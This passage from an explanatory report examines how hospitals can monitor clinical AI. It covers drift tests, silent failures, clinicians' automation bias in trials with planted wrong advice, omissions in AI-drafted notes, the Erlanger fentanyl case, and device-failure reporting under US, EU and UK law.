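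The upgrade made the model recall too many women, and in live use somebody would soon have complained about the extra work. An upgrade that lowered the scores would have been more dangerous, because the model would have cleared women who needed further tests and the lighter workload might not have prompted any complaints. The University of Glasgow reports that international guidelines on AI in radiology have cited the Grampian results. A larger UK trial, planned to start in autumn 2025, will test several models on a total of 660,000 women.

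### Testing for changes in the inputs

A hospital can also compare a model's current input data with its input data from the baseline period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of several that Dolin and colleagues list, measures the largest gap between two distributions. Suppose that 40% of 500 patients in the baseline period were over 65, compared with 55% of 500 recent patients, a gap of 15 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance would produce a gap above 8.6 points only about 5% of the time, so the test indicates drift.

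Drift in a model's inputs may be harmless. If a hospital opens a clinic for older people, its patients' ages will shift, but patients are no worse off if the model is equally accurate at every age. With very large samples, a statistical test for drift can detect differences too small to affect the model. A hospital that tests 50 inputs a week at the 5% level can also expect two or three false alarms a week when nothing has changed, so Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit false alarms across all the tests.

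Accuracy can also fall without any change in the inputs. Guan and colleagues give the example of updated clinical guidelines that assign a different diagnosis to the same patient. If a new guideline lowered the blood sugar level at which doctors diagnose diabetes, a model trained on the old definition would miss some patients who now count as diabetic. The patients and their blood test results would be the same as before, so a test for changes in the inputs would not detect the problem.

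Dolin and colleagues separate tests for changes in the input data from tests for a fall in accuracy. In their scheme, the hospital tests accuracy when the input data change significantly, and if accuracy has fallen, it looks for the patients affected. Input tests help a hospital decide when to collect reference results, but it should also collect some at regular intervals in case accuracy falls while the inputs stay the same.

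### Why a confident model can be wrong

Most image classifiers give each possible answer a number between 0 and 1. Hospitals can treat the highest number as a confidence score and have staff review cases with low scores. This works only if the model's wrong answers get lower scores than its correct ones.

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) use "silent failure" to mean a wrong answer with a high confidence score. They compared nine ways of calculating confidence on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, CT scans of lung nodules and microscope images of cells. Some test images resembled the training images. Others were blurred or brightened, came from different clinics, or showed kinds of disease absent from the training images.

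The main measure is the average error rate as the cases with the lowest confidence are removed one at a time. Suppose a model gets two of ten images wrong. If those two have the lowest confidence, the error rate falls from 20% to zero once staff set them aside, but if they have the highest, it rises to 100% when only two images remain. With the plain confidence score, this average was about 0.5% for skin lesions like those in training and 49.3% for unfamiliar types. The best of the nine methods reduced the average for unfamiliar types only to 45.5%.

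These types of lesion were chosen to make the test hard, so the figures do not predict error rates in a clinic. But none of the methods reliably prevented silent failures across the conditions. The more elaborate methods did not consistently improve on the plain score, as *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) had also reported.

The skin images suggest why a model can be confident when it is wrong. In the training data, harmless lesions tended to be smaller, brighter and rounder than cancers. Some cancers from another clinic had the same features, so the model classed them as harmless with high confidence. Brightening a photograph of a cancer could have the same effect. The confidence score reflects how closely a case resembles one group of training images, which can be misleading if the new patients or cameras differ from those in the training data.

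Even a well-calibrated confidence score leaves some errors undetected. If a model makes 1,000 predictions with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, 50 of them are wrong, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the 950 correct ones.

### Agreement among several models

Fang and colleagues developed a method that compares a commercial model's answer with those of five other models. It needs no access to the commercial model's inner workings, which vendors rarely provide. They trained the five on up to 18,370 head CT scans to detect bleeding inside the skull, and then tested the method on 2,919 scans. One of the models they monitored was a commercial product that the FDA had cleared:

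| | Commercial model right | Commercial model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

When all five other models agreed with the commercial model, it was wrong 8.5% of the time. When at least one disagreed, it was wrong 35% of the time, so disagreement is a useful warning. But all six models made the same mistake on 138 scans, which account for 23% of the commercial model's 592 errors. Most of these scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that looked like one, such as a calcium deposit or a tumour.

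Warning about every disagreement would flag 45% of the scans, and most of the warnings would be false. The researchers therefore set stricter rules with the help of radiologists. If the commercial model reported a bleed, the method advised less confidence in the result when no more than two of the five models agreed. If the commercial model reported no bleed, the method advised this only when none of the five agreed.

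They then estimated the effect for settings where different shares of patients have a bleed. Accuracy gains are relative to the commercial model alone, and they depend on radiologists correcting the errors that the method flags:

| Patients with a bleed | Reported bleed: accuracy gain | Reported bleed: false alarms | No bleed reported: accuracy gain | No bleed reported: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
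| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The method helps most in catching false reports of a bleed. It adds little for missed bleeds where bleeds are rare, because the commercial model is already right about 98% of the time when it reports none. Yet a missed bleed is the error a busy radiologist is least likely to discover without help. The test also used past scans, so it does not show whether radiologists would respond as the researchers hoped.

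Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, acknowledge that each new task needs its own labelled scans and its own set of models. They also found that the method worked less well for some sex, age and racial groups, probably because the training data underrepresented them. A hospital with few resources may be unable to build such a system. A new scanner could also cause all six models to make the same errors, in which case they would still agree.

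### Checking a model after a vendor's update

A vendor's update can make an earlier accuracy baseline obsolete. Developers of mammography models update their software regularly, but *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which compares versions of one such model, cites only one earlier comparison of successive versions. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* describes a comparison in which the updated software gave its highest score to a larger share of the cancers found at screening, but made no difference for cancers that appeared between screenings. A hospital that checked only the cancers found at screening would conclude that the update had helped, without learning that it made no difference for the harder cases.

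Before switching versions, a hospital can run both on the same stored cases and examine the cases where the results differ. It can also leave the old version running silently for a while, as the four health systems did with the Epic model. Either method lets the hospital distinguish a change in the software from a change in the patients.

Language models are harder to check because their answers are written text and can vary from one day to the next. Guan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-4 became worse at following instructions over time, and suggest that improving a model for one purpose can make it worse at another. The finding is weak evidence of how much current models change, but the same test can still be run. Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their proposals because, they argue, monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler predictive models.

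A hospital could keep a fixed set of 200 questions typical of its own use, with answers that clinicians have approved. Asking each question twice before an update would show how much the model's answers ordinarily vary. Suppose 20 answers (10%) differ in substance between the two attempts, and 50 (25%) differ after the update. The update has probably changed the model's behaviour, but not necessarily for the worse. If 30 of the 50 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the model now gives ten fewer correct answers. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 20% of the time, so the hospital would need more questions before concluding that accuracy had fallen. It should also replace some questions from time to time, in case they have entered the model's training data.

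### How common monitoring is

Only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after launch, according to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite. The share of tools that are monitored may be higher or lower, because hospitals may check tools whose vendors have no plan, and vendors may not follow their plans. Dolin and colleagues describe existing checks as often manual and sporadic, and Wong and colleagues report in their 2026 study that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them locally. These descriptions suggest that many models run unchecked, but they do not establish how many hospitals monitor theirs.

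Fang and colleagues argue in a 2026 policy brief that individual hospitals cannot do all the monitoring themselves, and that policymakers should consider requiring vendors to make monitoring possible as a condition of use. The sample sizes needed support this argument. A service that screens 3,000 women a year would need more than three years to collect 69 cancers, and the vendor might replace the model more than once in that time.

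## Relying on clinicians to catch the system's errors

Measuring a model's accuracy can take months. A common safeguard in the meantime is to have a clinician review every output before acting on it. For example, a doctor reads the AI's draft note before signing it, or a radiologist examines the mammogram as well as the model's result. How well this works depends on how often clinicians notice wrong outputs, which researchers have tested by giving them wrong advice.

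### How many errors a reviewer leaves

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors:

10 errors − 6 caught = 4 uncaught

Review has prevented more than half of the errors from reaching patients, but clinicians have read about 167 outputs for each error they caught. Only one output in 100 contains an error, so a doctor who reviews 20 a day encounters one every five working days on average, and would be right 99% of the time by approving everything without reading it.

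People searching for something rare tend to miss it more often than people searching for something common, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, computer aids for reading mammograms reduce the effect when they are accurate, but readers rely on them too much and miss more cancers when the aids are inaccurate.

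A more accurate model may therefore leave as many uncaught errors as a worse one. If a new version made 5 errors in 1,000 outputs instead of 10, but reviewers grew to trust it and caught only 20% of them, 4 errors would still get through.

### Wrong diagnoses from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

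Three reviewers, who did not know which advice a doctor had received, scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the model was optional and that about 70% of participants used it.

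These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether these doctors would have done better alone.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients, each presented as a short description with at least one CT or MRI image. Some radiologists worked unaided, and others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The researchers added no errors to the advice but left the model's own mistakes in place.

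| Format of the advice | Model's diagnosis correct | Radiologists who gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

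Chance could readily explain all of these improvements except the last. With two of the three formats, the radiologists rejected wrong advice about 70% of the time. The wrong advice may have influenced them less than this suggests, because some who gave the model's wrong diagnosis might have reached it unaided.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors. In their results, it misled radiologists less often than the list did, but about as often as the bare diagnosis. Its overall advantage over the bare diagnosis may have come partly from the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step, and partly from radiologists being more willing to follow correct advice. The error figures also depend on very few patients, since the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

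The list may have misled radiologists because it looked complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees five named diseases is less likely to think of a sixth.

### Wrong readings of mammograms

A model can also mislead clinicians by marking nothing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer and 14 on which it raised a false alarm. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. At those rates, a typical reader would find about ten of 14 such cancers unaided and five or six with the AI.

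The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them, so the missing mark apparently changed where they looked as well as what they decided. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience.

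Other radiologists have been more sceptical of AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check first readings of 220 women's mammograms. The first reader was either another radiologist or a commercial AI, whose maker employs one of the researchers. The odds that the second reader overturned a wrong first reading were roughly twice as high if it came from the AI. When the researchers disclosed whether a radiologist or the AI had made the first reading, the share of cases in which the second reader corrected an error rose from 13.6% to 19.1%.

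Even with this extra scrutiny, the final decision was right for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI also raised more false alarms than the radiologists. The scrutiny mainly removed false alarms. Across all first readings, the second readers cancelled 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). False alarms were marked with a box that the second reader could examine and reject, whereas finding a missed cancer meant searching an unmarked image.

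### Whether experience helps

In a 2023 experiment led by the German radiologist Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI, were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish the AI's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The radiologists classed as very experienced had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America.

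Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiologists in training on 15 invented patients. Each case was a written report with an AI estimate of cancer risk. In one version the estimate was appropriate, and in the other the researchers had changed it by 33 to 80 percentage points. The figures below for these trainees are the share who chose the right next step, such as a biopsy.

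| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman: early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman: advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but the advanced trainees resisted wrong advice far better than radiologists with many more years of practice. This may be because the trainees read a description of the lump that included the evidence against the AI, and the wrong estimates were far from the right ones, while Dratsch's radiologists had to judge the images themselves. The trainee study was also small, with ten people in each group.

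Some of the early-stage trainees' mistakes were dangerous. When the AI rated a cancer as low risk, the share of these trainees who chose the right next step fell from 92% to 48%. When the AI's estimate was wrong, their median confidence in it fell only from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, while the advanced trainees' fell from 5 to 1.

However, clinicians do not always reject advice they doubt. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, clinicians trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. Specialists judging the kind of image they see every day may have more reason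 to trust themselves.

Clinicians may catch fewer errors in everyday practice than in these experiments. In most of the experiments, between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong, so participants had frequent reminders that the AI could fail. A clinician who sees one error in 100 outputs gets few such reminders. On the other hand, a doctor in a clinic can question the patient or order another test, and has more at stake than a participant reading an invented case.

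### Errors in AI-written notes

A doctor reviewing a draft note has to compare it with a conversation that may have ended hours earlier. The draft may, for example, report a normal heart examination that never took place or omit a bad reaction to penicillin that the patient mentioned.

Figures for these errors depend heavily on how researchers count them. Suppose a patient mentions 40 medically relevant facts, and the AI writes a 30-sentence note that invents one statement and omits two facts. The invention rate is 3.3% (1 of 30 sentences), and the omission rate is 5% (2 of 40 facts). The share of notes with an error is 100%, because the only note contains errors. A low rate per sentence can also mean many faulty notes. If 1% of sentences contain an invention, and the inventions occur independently, about 26% of 30-sentence notes will have at least one (1 − 0.99^30).

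Error rates should also account for severity, since an invented dose is more serious than an invented remark about the weather. The doctor who signed the note can count only the errors he or she noticed, so someone else should do the counting by comparing the note with a recording.

To find out how many errors clinicians correct, a hospital needs the recording, the AI's draft and the signed note. The number of edits is a poor substitute, because doctors also edit for style, and a draft signed without changes may have been either accurate or unread. An imaginary audit of 100 notes might give these results:

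| Type of error | In the drafts | Left in the signed notes | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 20 | 4 | 80% |
| Omissions | 20 | 12 | 40% |
| Total | 40 | 16 | 60% |

The check on omissions would be much weaker than the overall figure of 60% implies. Such a gap is likely because a doctor can catch an invention by reading a sentence and asking whether it is true, but catching an omission requires remembering the whole conversation and checking that each important fact is in the note. After 20 patients, the doctor may no longer remember which one mentioned penicillin.

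Omissions are also hard to discover later. If a patient's reaction to penicillin never entered the record, the next doctor has nothing to question, whereas an invented examination result may conflict with an earlier note. If the hospital deletes recordings after a few weeks, the only way to recover the fact is to ask the patient again.

### The fentanyl thefts at Erlanger

Some software is meant to check on people, and staff may take a lack of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes such a case at Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga. The hospital used Sentri7, AI software from Wolters Kluwer that looks for signs that staff are stealing drugs. Such programs track each vial from the cabinet to the patient by comparing electronic drug cabinet records with patients' health records.

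In March 2025, a nurse anaesthetist began taking fentanyl left over from operations, according to an order by the Tennessee Board of Nursing. He used it once or twice a week at first, and daily by June. Around 30 June, colleagues saw him slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed while on duty. He failed a drug test, and the hospital fired him. An audit then found about five occasions when the software Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, as well as other mismatches between the drugs dispensed and the leftovers recorded as discarded. According to the order, the software should have flagged these mismatches too.

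The failure lasted about four months, and its cause is still unclear. According to the nursing board's order, Sentri7 was in an "initial learning phase" at the hospital. A Wolters Kluwer executive, speaking generally, told reporters the software has no such phase, because the company trains it on nine to 12 months of a new hospital's past data. One outside expert asked whether users had made a mistake, because detecting this kind of theft is among the software's most basic tasks. Jacob Smith, a pharmacist who oversees drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, said such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. Erlanger declined to comment.

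A 2022 study had given hospitals reason to trust the software. Researchers ran an earlier version on two years of data from ten hospitals, and it identified all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs, between a week and a year and a half sooner than people had. The lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. The test also included only thieves who had already been caught, so it could not show how many others the software would miss.

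The audit's count is small for someone who was taking fentanyl every day by June. Many of the thefts may have left matching records, for instance if he recorded a leftover dose as discarded and then kept it. Comparing records would not reveal those thefts. A hospital could catch some of them by having a second person watch the drug being discarded, or by testing a random sample of returned syringes for fentanyl.

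The colleagues noticed because they were watching the nurse rather than the records, much as a second sensor can contradict a machine's display. But they noticed only once he was visibly impaired at work. Smith, whose hospital employs people solely to work with the software, warned that anyone who relies on it for every signal will miss thefts.

### Recording one's own judgement first

Clinicians can write down their own answer before they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right and fell by 4.8% when it was wrong, or by 9.6% among students. These losses are much smaller than those in Dratsch's experiment, but the tasks and readers were different, so answering first may not be the reason.

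Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, which found that diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy if doctors see them before forming a first idea, but make little difference afterwards. Requiring clinicians to complete the task unaided before they see the AI's advice protects them from bad advice, but may therefore also reduce the benefit of good advice. It also takes time. The requirement makes most sense where the AI is often wrong or where a missed disease would be very harmful.

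For notes, a shorter version might be enough. The doctor could jot down the three most important facts as the patient leaves, and later check that the draft includes them. This would target omissions, the errors a doctor is least likely to notice by reading the draft alone.

### Showing uncertainty, reasons and sources

A display can show the reviewer which outputs to doubt. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

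The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the doctors received all the cues together, the trial doesn't show which of them helped. The researchers also planted the errors, and other models may recognise a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could be green beside a wrong answer.

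Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's output helps clinicians catch its errors. For radiologists, heatmaps show which part of an image influenced the AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which heatmaps cut the rate of automation bias by roughly half, to 32 of 180 readings (17.8%). Without them, the rate was 41.7% among the least experienced readers and 30.0% among the most experienced. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. The difference may lie in whether clinicians can check the explanation. A radiologist can see that a heatmap centred on normal tissue is wrong, but a fluent written explanation can be just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong.

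In a draft note, the easiest explanation to check is a link from each statement to the part of the conversation it came from. A doctor who doubts a normal heart examination recorded in the note can click on it and find that nobody mentioned one. Links do little to reveal omissions, since a missing sentence has no link. To reveal those, the software would have to display the transcript and highlight medical statements that have no counterpart in the note. The software would still have to recognise which statements matter, so it could miss the same facts as the draft.

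A general warning is easier to provide than any of these displays. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. However, the participants were 175 university students who classified invented tissue samples, and the doctors in Pakistan made many errors despite 20 hours of training. Clinicians may also find it hard to learn from experience that an AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated a series of invented patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less responsive to a drug. The doctors saw how each patient fared, which was enough to show that the labels meant nothing, but they still struggled to learn this.

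### Planting known errors

A hospital can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding a few deliberately wrong outputs to the ones they review in daily work, as the experiments with planted advice did for research. For example, it might give a doctor a draft note that lists a false allergy and, if the doctor signs it, withdraw the note before it enters the patient's record.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. The hospital can use this rate to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. If the same reviewers reported six real errors in 1,000 outputs, the total was probably about 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10, so they missed about four. Using the ends of the interval instead of 60% gives a total between about 8 and 13.

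A hospital can run 50 tests in about 13 working days if 20 doctors each review 20 outputs a day and it plants one error per 100 outputs. In this example, planting also doubles the error rate, from one in 100 outputs to two, which may itself make reviewers more alert because of the low prevalence effect.

Planted errors give an accurate estimate of how often reviewers catch real errors only if they are as hard to notice as the real ones. Wildly wrong doses are easy to invent but also easy to catch, so a test made of them would overstate the reviewers' performance. The hospital should include omissions and reproduce errors its own AI has made. It must also ensure that no planted error reaches a patient, and tell staff in advance that tests will occur. If doctors expect to be punished for failing, they may reject correct outputs to be safe.

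The same method works for software that monitors people. Erlanger could have entered a record of a fictional vial of fentanyl that left the cabinet but never reached a patient, then checked whether Sentri7 flagged it. Repeating the test in the operating rooms would have addressed Smith's concern that the software is weaker there.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Clinicians can overrule a wrong output only if they could have done the task without the AI. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces the worry about lost skill to automation research in the 1990s. It argues that doctors put less effort into forming another interpretation when they are given a fluent recommendation. That is a plausible way to lose a skill, but the argument doesn't measure the loss. The experiments on wrong advice measure the advice's immediate effect on decisions, so they don't show whether months of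 using AI make clinicians worse at working without it.

In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, the advanced group, which resisted the AI's wrong estimates, had completed a rotation in breast imaging. If AI takes over much of the routine reading in such rotations, future trainees may finish them with less practice at judging images unaided. But the advanced and early-stage groups also differed in years of training and perhaps in other ways, and the early-stage trainees were less accurate even when the AI was right. The study therefore supports a link between skill and resistance to wrong estimates, though it does not show that AI removes the skill.

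A direct test would measure the same clinicians unaided before they start using AI and again a year later, alongside a similar group who never used it. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether a fall in performance came from using AI or from something else, such as a heavier workload or a change in the patients. The test would also need many cases. By the calculation used earlier for models, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 69 patients with cancer, even if the 90% is known exactly.

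Clinicians whose unaided skill has declined may still do better with AI than clinicians ever did alone. Suppose readers once found 80% of cancers, and now find 88% with AI but only 70% without it. Patients are better off when the AI is working normally. The lost skill matters when the AI is unavailable, or when it fails silently and the reader is the only remaining check. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how often that happens, which a hospital can't know without monitoring its model.

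Clinicians could preserve the skill by regularly working without AI, but some patients would then lose any benefit the AI brings. Practising on stored cases with known results avoids this problem. For example, a radiologist could read 20 old mammograms a month with the AI switched off, including some with cancers that the model had missed. The hospital could also use these readings to check whether its reviewers can still find what the model does not mark.

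## Reporting failures beyond one hospital

Hospitals that use the same product are exposed to the same faults, but each one sees only its own cases. Suppose an AI program that checks head scans for bleeding starts to miss one extra bleed a year at each of 200 hospitals. Staff could dismiss a single miss as bad luck, but anyone who saw all 200 would suspect the program. The clinics that used the Therac-25 had no such view of all the cases together.

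### From the clinician to a recall

A radiologist who notices one of these missed bleeds would normally tell the hospital's safety team, which would tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer would investigate and, if the fault could seriously injure someone, report it to the FDA. The manufacturer might then issue a recall, which can mean withdrawing the product or correcting it in place, for example with a software update. The recall notice would warn the other 199 hospitals.

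Reporting can stop at any of these points. If the radiologist had a 50% chance of recognising the program's error, and each of the three reports that should follow had a 50% chance of being made, the FDA would learn of about 6% (0.5^4) of the 200 missed bleeds, which is 12 or 13 cases.

The radiologist may not suspect the software, especially if she missed the bleed too. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons for under-reporting, including failure to connect an event with a device, not knowing how to report, and a culture of not reporting. Hospitals also fail to capture about half of the harm their patients suffer, whatever its cause.

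Someone who suspects the AI may still find that the report form has no place for the problem. The FDA's system sorts events into deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Babic, Cohen and colleagues point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) that the system offers no way to report drift, because a change in a hospital's patients is not an adverse event.

The system does not cover some products. A 2016 law exempts most EHR software from FDA regulation as a medical device, along with some decision support software that lets clinicians check the basis for its advice. The methotrexate reminder would probably be exempt, as would many AI tools that only draft notes. A hospital can still tell the vendor about a fault, but the vendor may have no duty to tell anyone else.

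Contracts can also discourage disclosure. Some EHR vendors used to forbid customers from sharing screenshots or discussing safety problems publicly. US rules from 2020 bar developers of certified health record software from imposing such terms, but the rules don't cover every company that sells AI to hospitals. Even without a restrictive contract, a hospital's lawyers may worry that a written report will help a patient sue.

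### What the law requires

Medical device laws put most of the duty to report on manufacturers:

| | What manufacturers must report | Usual deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Rule published in December 1995 |
| European Union | Serious incidents, corrective actions, and rising trends in lesser incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious threat to public health | Applied from May 2021 |
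| Great Britain | Much the same as in the EU | Same as in the EU | In force from June 2025 |

The duty to report trends is the most useful of these for silent failures. If the program for head scans missed slightly more bleeds each month, a European manufacturer would have to report a statistically significant increase even if no single case was serious. EU and British rules also require manufacturers to plan continuing surveillance of each device, instead of only responding to events. But a manufacturer can't detect a trend in missed bleeds unless hospitals report them to the manufacturer.

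US hospitals have a narrower reporting duty than manufacturers. They must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that has not yet hurt anyone. A hospital that discovers a silent failure before it injures a patient therefore has no federal duty to warn others.

The EU's AI Act will add monitoring and incident-reporting duties for high-risk AI. Lawmakers have delayed these duties, which will not begin before August 2028 for most medical devices.

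When a manufacturer corrects a device in Europe, it must send users a field safety notice. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, collected these notices from the websites of regulators in 18 countries. They found 179 different notices about 39 of the 903 AI devices they studied. The notices were not all in one place, so a hospital checking whether others had trouble with a product would have to search many of the same websites.

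### What the US database can and cannot show

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must file certain reports, and clinicians and patients may file them voluntarily. The FDA does not confirm that a report is true or that the device caused the event. Reuters found one report alleging that an ultrasound program mislabeled parts of a fetus.

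Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices. Of these, 319 concerned a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and 275 concerned a DarioHealth glucose monitor, so two products accounted for 63% of the reports. Their manufacturers may have been more careful about reporting, or more people may have used them, so they weren't necessarily the least safe.

Many reports lacked basic details, and the gaps were larger for AI devices than for medical devices in general:

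| Missing detail | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Finding the cause of a silent failure can require knowing when and where it happened. In Grampian, researchers traced a sudden rise in the mammography model's recalls to a software upgrade because they knew the month and the machine. They could not have made that connection from undated reports from unnamed hospitals.

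The categories can also mislead readers about whether a device caused harm. Both of the deaths in the 943 reports involved users of the glucose monitor. One death was unrelated to the device, according to the report. In the other case, the user had many health problems and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved. In a third case, a hospital patient with a negative result from HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans, later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

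A low number of reports can also be misleading. Only two reports concerned the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely. In both, the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, so staff could have assumed that a deteriorating patient was stable.

The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so it cannot show which is safer. Suppose device A has 50 reports and device B has 10. If hospitals used A a million times and B only 20,000 times, the rates would be:

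A: 50 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5 per 100,000 uses

B: 10 ÷ 20,000 = 50 per 100,000 uses

Device B has a fifth as many reports as Device A but ten times the reporting rate. Even this comparison of rates assumes that users of both devices report the same share of problems.

Some AI failures would not appear in reports about individual patients, even if everyone reported conscientiously. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 have it. If the model were right, about 80 would have it. But no single healthy patient proves the model wrong, because it gave each patient a 20% chance of being healthy. To find the error, someone has to compare the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group.

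When the number of uses is unknown, researchers can still estimate a failure rate by reviewing every case in a sample. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of language model advice at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things, but neither could have come from a database of voluntary reports.

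### What causes the reported problems

Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite an analysis of 266 FDA reports about machine-learning devices. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm. The main contributor was a problem with the data entering the device, such as incomplete or distorted images, in 82% of the reports, and an error by the algorithm in 25 reports, or about 9%. Mistakes in using the devices accounted for 7% of the reports but were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm.

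Algorithms may fail more often than these reports suggest. A mammography system accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and staff can spot an image with a piece missing more easily than a plausible but wrong result. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports and hospitals filed 11, so the figures also depend on which problems manufacturers learned about and considered reportable.

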